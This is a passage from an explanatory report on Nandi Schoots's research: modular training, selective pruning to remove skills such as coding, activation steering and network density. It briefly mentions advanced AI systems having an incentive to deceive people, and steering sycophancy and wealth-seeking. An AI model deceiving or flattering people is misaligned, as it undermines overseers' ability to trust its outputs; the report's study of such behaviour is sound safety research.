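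The follow-up, by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, appears on Golechha's MATS page too. Its method begins by dividing the neurons on either side of a layer's weights into the same number of groups, usually four, and pairing the groups up to form modules. It then measures how much of the total weight lies inside the modules:

C = sum of squared weights inside modules / sum of all squared weights

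C is 1 if the modules don't interact. With four equal modules and random weights, it is about 0.25. Training minimises the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets how much modularity counts. The 2024 version used plain weights instead of squares, so positive and negative weights could cancel out.

Pythia-70M initially scored 0.24 with four modules, no better than chance, even though the team used an algorithm to look for good groups. After two passes of fine-tuning with the new loss, it scored 0.97. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the circuits for recognising each class had on average 61.25% more parameters in an ordinary network than in a modular one, and smaller circuits should be easier to study.

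The 2025 paper argues that this was a real reorganisation rather than a side effect of deleting connections, since by its count the connections between modules make up only about 0.4% of the network. But the circuits take up only around 1% of the network or less, so losing a few connections could account for much of the difference.

The bigger change concerned specialisation. The researchers tested for it by switching off all modules but one to see what that module could do alone, then switching off only that module to see what the network could no longer do. In the 2024 experiments, different modules handled different classes. For example, one module was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. The researchers took this as evidence that modular training had produced specialised modules, but they had tested only modular networks. The 2025 team also tested ordinary networks and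 found that arbitrary groups of neurons specialised in much the same way. In a Gemma model trained on chemistry questions, neither version specialised, and the modular one performed worse.

The 2025 paper concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". Golechha withdrew the 2024 preprint in July 2025, presumably because of this result. A comparison with ordinary networks would have caught the problem the first time. The group later ran that comparison and published the result, even though it contradicted the title of their earlier paper.

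The team suggest that four modules may be the wrong level of detail, and that skills might separate at another. Another option is to decide in advance which parameters should hold a skill. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers trained a model so that text labelled as biology updated only a designated set of parameters, which they could then remove. At any given level of performance on other topics, this removed more biology knowledge than leaving the biology articles out of the training data. Unlabelled biology text also mostly updated the designated parameters, so the method can tolerate some labelling mistakes. Developers must choose the unwanted skill before training, whereas selective pruning works on a finished model.

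## What Schoots has said about useful research

In her MATS profile, Schoots says she is looking for questions that "cut to the core of human understanding" and hopes one day to find natural laws that make very specific predictions and hold in many contexts. In the meantime, she works on a variety of projects that caught her interest. Someone choosing a project with these aims would ask whether the answer is likely to hold for many kinds of network, and whether an experiment could prove it wrong.

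A third-person biography from the Future of Life Institute is more practical in emphasis, describing her as using the science of deep learning to control models before and during training. This suggests she chooses questions whose answers a developer could use while building a model. The modular training work with Golechha fits this description. Steering and pruning fit it less well, because both change a model that has already finished training. Her focus may have shifted since those papers, or she may be happy to supervise good projects outside it.

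Neither profile explains how she chooses between projects or what she advises newcomers to do. The papers she co-wrote discuss method more, but the views in them are shared with her co-authors.

### General laws and short projects

One of these papers, *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024), comes close to a search for laws. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues started from Parkinson's law, the saying that work expands to fill the time available, and asked whether a neural network similarly expands to fill the weights available, even when fewer would do.

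They trained small image-recognition networks of different widths, from a tenth of the standard width to five times the standard. They then set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, 2% at a time, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The share of weights left at that point is the network's effective density:

effective density = weights left after pruning / weights before pruning

The team didn't retrain the networks between steps, because they wanted to measure the solution that training had found, not the smallest one possible. If a task needs a fixed number of weights, a wider network should have the same number left and so a much lower density.

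| Network | Tenth of standard width | Standard width | Widest tested | Widest, if the number of weights left were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 70.6% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 6.0% |
| Convolutional, trained with Adam | 77.8% | 43.0% | 36.4% | 11.0% |
| Convolutional, trained with Adagrad | 55.8% | 29.3% | 29.5% | 7.5% |
| Residual | 55.0% | 53.1% | 54.4% | 26.4% |

Adam and Adagrad are two rules for adjusting weights during training. The widest fully connected network was five times the standard width, and the widest of the others were twice the standard.

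The residual networks come closest to following a law. Their density stayed between 53% and 55% while the number of weights grew about 32-fold. The abstract's description of the prunable proportion as "largely invariant to model size" is too strong for the fully connected networks, whose density more than halved. Their solution still expanded a great deal, since the number of weights left after pruning grew about 37-fold while the network grew 81-fold.

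The team found the pattern harder to explain. One idea was that weights that start small stay small, so the starting values determine how much researchers can prune. The team compared the smallest 40% of weights before training with the smallest 40% after, which would overlap by 16% if they were unrelated. In the first layer of the standard-width networks, the overlap was 59% for the convolutional network trained with Adam but only 7% for the fully connected one. The idea might therefore explain the pattern in convolutional networks but not in fully connected ones. Two other ideas, that wider networks learn different functions or have more specialised neurons, also remained unsettled.

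Schoots and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to other architectures and tasks, although they note that another group's results for three sizes of the language model OPT agree with theirs. A proposed law could fail on any new architecture, task or training rule, and checking them takes time, so a search for laws is hard to fit into a 12-week paper. The team ran each setting with ten random starting points and five ways of dividing the data, and still covered only small image networks.

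In *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Schoots and Cope (2023) tested a general rule on a smaller scale. They joined two networks by a channel that could carry only a fixed number of bits (zeros and ones), and proposed that a bit's entropy, or unpredictability, indicates how useful it will be on data unlike the training data. A bit that is 1 half the time has the maximum entropy of 1, while a bit that is 1 only 5% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29. Removing the low-entropy bits could notably improve performance on three unfamiliar datasets. Removing the highest-entropy bits did disproportionate harm on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

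The pruning work uses the same idea. Pochinkov and Schoots argue that a neuron that takes many different values can carry more information than one that is nearly always zero, and they use this to justify their importance measures. So a small project can use a general idea without having to establish a law.

The 2023 Labs project narrowed a large problem in a different way. AI Safety Hub presents it as a step towards finding out what advanced AI systems know, even when they may have an incentive to deceive people. That is far too much for 12 weeks, and the team instead studied the loss function of one existing method, using ready-made models and datasets. In their paper, they call the accuracy gain tentative and suggest manageable next steps, such as checking whether a few labelled examples are enough to choose λ.

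A short project can produce a general result if the result is mathematical, because a proof covers every case. Another 2023 Labs team, supervised by Joar Skalse, compared 17 ways of specifying a task for a learning agent and worked out when each could express everything that another could. Schoots has also done mathematical work. Her Future of Life Institute biography lists an interest in functional equivalences, where different representations of a model compute the same thing. She and a co-author, Villani, wrote *Any Deep ReLU Network Is Shallow*, which *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) cites. As its title indicates, the paper is about rewriting networks with many layers as networks with few. Mathematical work may be the best way to pursue her stated ambition in a short programme, though participants would need the right background.

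The organisers of the first AI Safety Camp, including Schoots, wanted participants to do "concrete research work intended to lead to published papers", in teams with tightly defined projects. They hoped for at least three promising draft papers, and for at least three participants to find funding or a research job within a year. A project could also be too narrow. The team of five split in two partly because one topic seemed too small for five people. The organisers wrote their account as a group, so it shows what Schoots helped to plan but doesn't establish her personal views.

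Even a small project can test a prediction that might be wrong. In 2021, Schoots presented a study of the common belief that symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, is safer than neural networks. According to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *Nandi Schoots’ paper on the safety properties of inductive logic programming* (2021), she and her co-authors checked one symbolic method against specific safety properties. The later papers often test expectations in a similar way. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, and van der Weij and colleagues expected Python to be easier to steer against than code in general. Both teams reported results that contradicted their expectations.

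### Coding as a stand-in for dangerous skills

Pochinkov and Schoots chose coding as a test case for removing skills from models because it is a common and powerful skill with excellent datasets, and because studying it carries little risk. They hoped the same method would later work on harmful skills such as manipulation.

Coding is also easy to measure by next-token accuracy, although the code and text datasets overlap a little because programs contain comments in English and discussions of programming contain code. Pochinkov and Schoots think cleaner data would slightly improve their results.

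The main objection is that success with coding may not carry over to a dangerous skill. Code has its own keywords, symbols and layout, whereas manipulation uses the same language as honest persuasion and probably draws on much of the same knowledge about people. In the pruning results, similar skills such as Python and other coding were harder to separate, and manipulation may well be closer to that case.

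Pochinkov and Schoots answer that their method is task-agnostic. It needs only a small dataset that represents the unwanted skill, and they also tried it on toxic comments and image classes. The toxicity experiment helps their case because toxicity is a real harm. But a method that can be applied to any skill won't necessarily succeed on every skill, and toxic comments are often recognisable from their wording in a way that manipulation isn't. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that the method works only when a dataset neatly captures the skill, and that often no such dataset exists.

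Coding therefore seems most useful as a first test of whether a method is worth trying on a dangerous skill such as manipulation. A method that can't separate code from ordinary text is unlikely to do better there. If a method passes, researchers would still have to measure how well it works on manipulation.

The paper also argues that developing pruning methods is itself fairly safe. Fine-tuning methods that weaken a skill can typically strengthen it as well, so someone could misuse them. Pruning isolates a skill but doesn't improve it. That advantage doesn't extend to steering, since Van der Weij and colleagues made their model either more or less focused on quick rewards by adding or subtracting the same kind of vector.

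### Measuring what is lost

Any method for removing a skill could succeed by ruining the whole model. Van der Weij and colleagues call this a "silly solution", so they tracked the alignment tax throughout. They expected some loss by default, because far more changes to a model's activations would worsen its predictions than improve them.

How much performance loss is acceptable depends on the use. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that a developer could stop pruning when performance has fallen by a chosen amount on the retain set, or far enough on the forget set. They also warn against comparing the side effects of methods with different aims. When they pruned the largest OPT model until its perplexity on code was 64 times as high, its perplexity on general text doubled. An earlier steering method pushed a model towards the topic of weddings without increasing its perplexity, but that involved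 a single word rather than a broad skill.

It is harder to say whether a measured loss of skill makes a model safer. The 20% fall in accuracy on code that van der Weij and colleagues had doubts about could matter a great deal, since one wrong token can stop a program from running, or very little, if most of the new mistakes were in comments and variable names. Running the programs that a steered or pruned model writes would be a more direct test than counting correct tokens. The team had somewhat better grounds for trusting their measure of behaviours such as wealth-seeking, because earlier research had found that steering's effect on multiple-choice answers carried over to free writing.

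### What a failed attempt shows

A researcher who tries steering has to choose the example texts, the way to compute the vector, the layer and the strength. Van der Weij and colleagues therefore say that a failure in one set-up doesn't prove that steering is ineffective, because a slightly different set-up might work. For example, they had trouble steering sycophancy, though other researchers had succeeded, and they suspected this was because they had used only political questions.

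*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) is another example. The team added vectors to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, to make it do six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, average accuracy was 29.2% without mean-centring and 45.7% with it. But mean-centring didn't help at every layer, so someone who tested it only at a layer where it didn't help might have given up on it. The team also couldn't predict which layers would benefit. They had guessed that mean-centring would help most where activations were most strongly offset from zero, but the differences between layers didn't appear to support this.

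If researchers take this argument too far, no result could count against a method. The best protection is to report exactly what they tried. Van der Weij and colleagues tested 14 strengths at each of eight layers for the individual behaviours, and then combined the vectors in eight ways. That is good evidence for their narrower conclusion that the easiest ways of merging vectors don't work, at least on the one model they used. A Labs team could reasonably publish a negative result of this size after 12 weeks.

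### Cheap methods as baselines

Pochinkov and Schoots offer selective pruning as a baseline, a simple method that takes little compute and that later methods should be able to beat. They cite estimates that several existing unlearning methods take between 2% and 9% as much compute as retraining a model, which is still a lot for a large language model. Their own experiments needed only one graphics card. Li and colleagues later used selective pruning as a baseline when testing their alternatives.

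Jorgensen and colleagues make a similar case for simplicity. Mean-centring requires only a dataset that shows the desired behaviour, whereas some other methods also need a short description of it or a lot of computation. For a small team with three months, a method that is quick to set up leaves more time to check the results.

Limited computing power can also restrict what a team learns. Schoots and colleagues couldn't train their widest convolutional and residual networks on a single high-end graphics card, so the density results for those networks stop at twice the standard width. Pochinkov and Schoots skipped the retraining test because it would have taken too much computing power.
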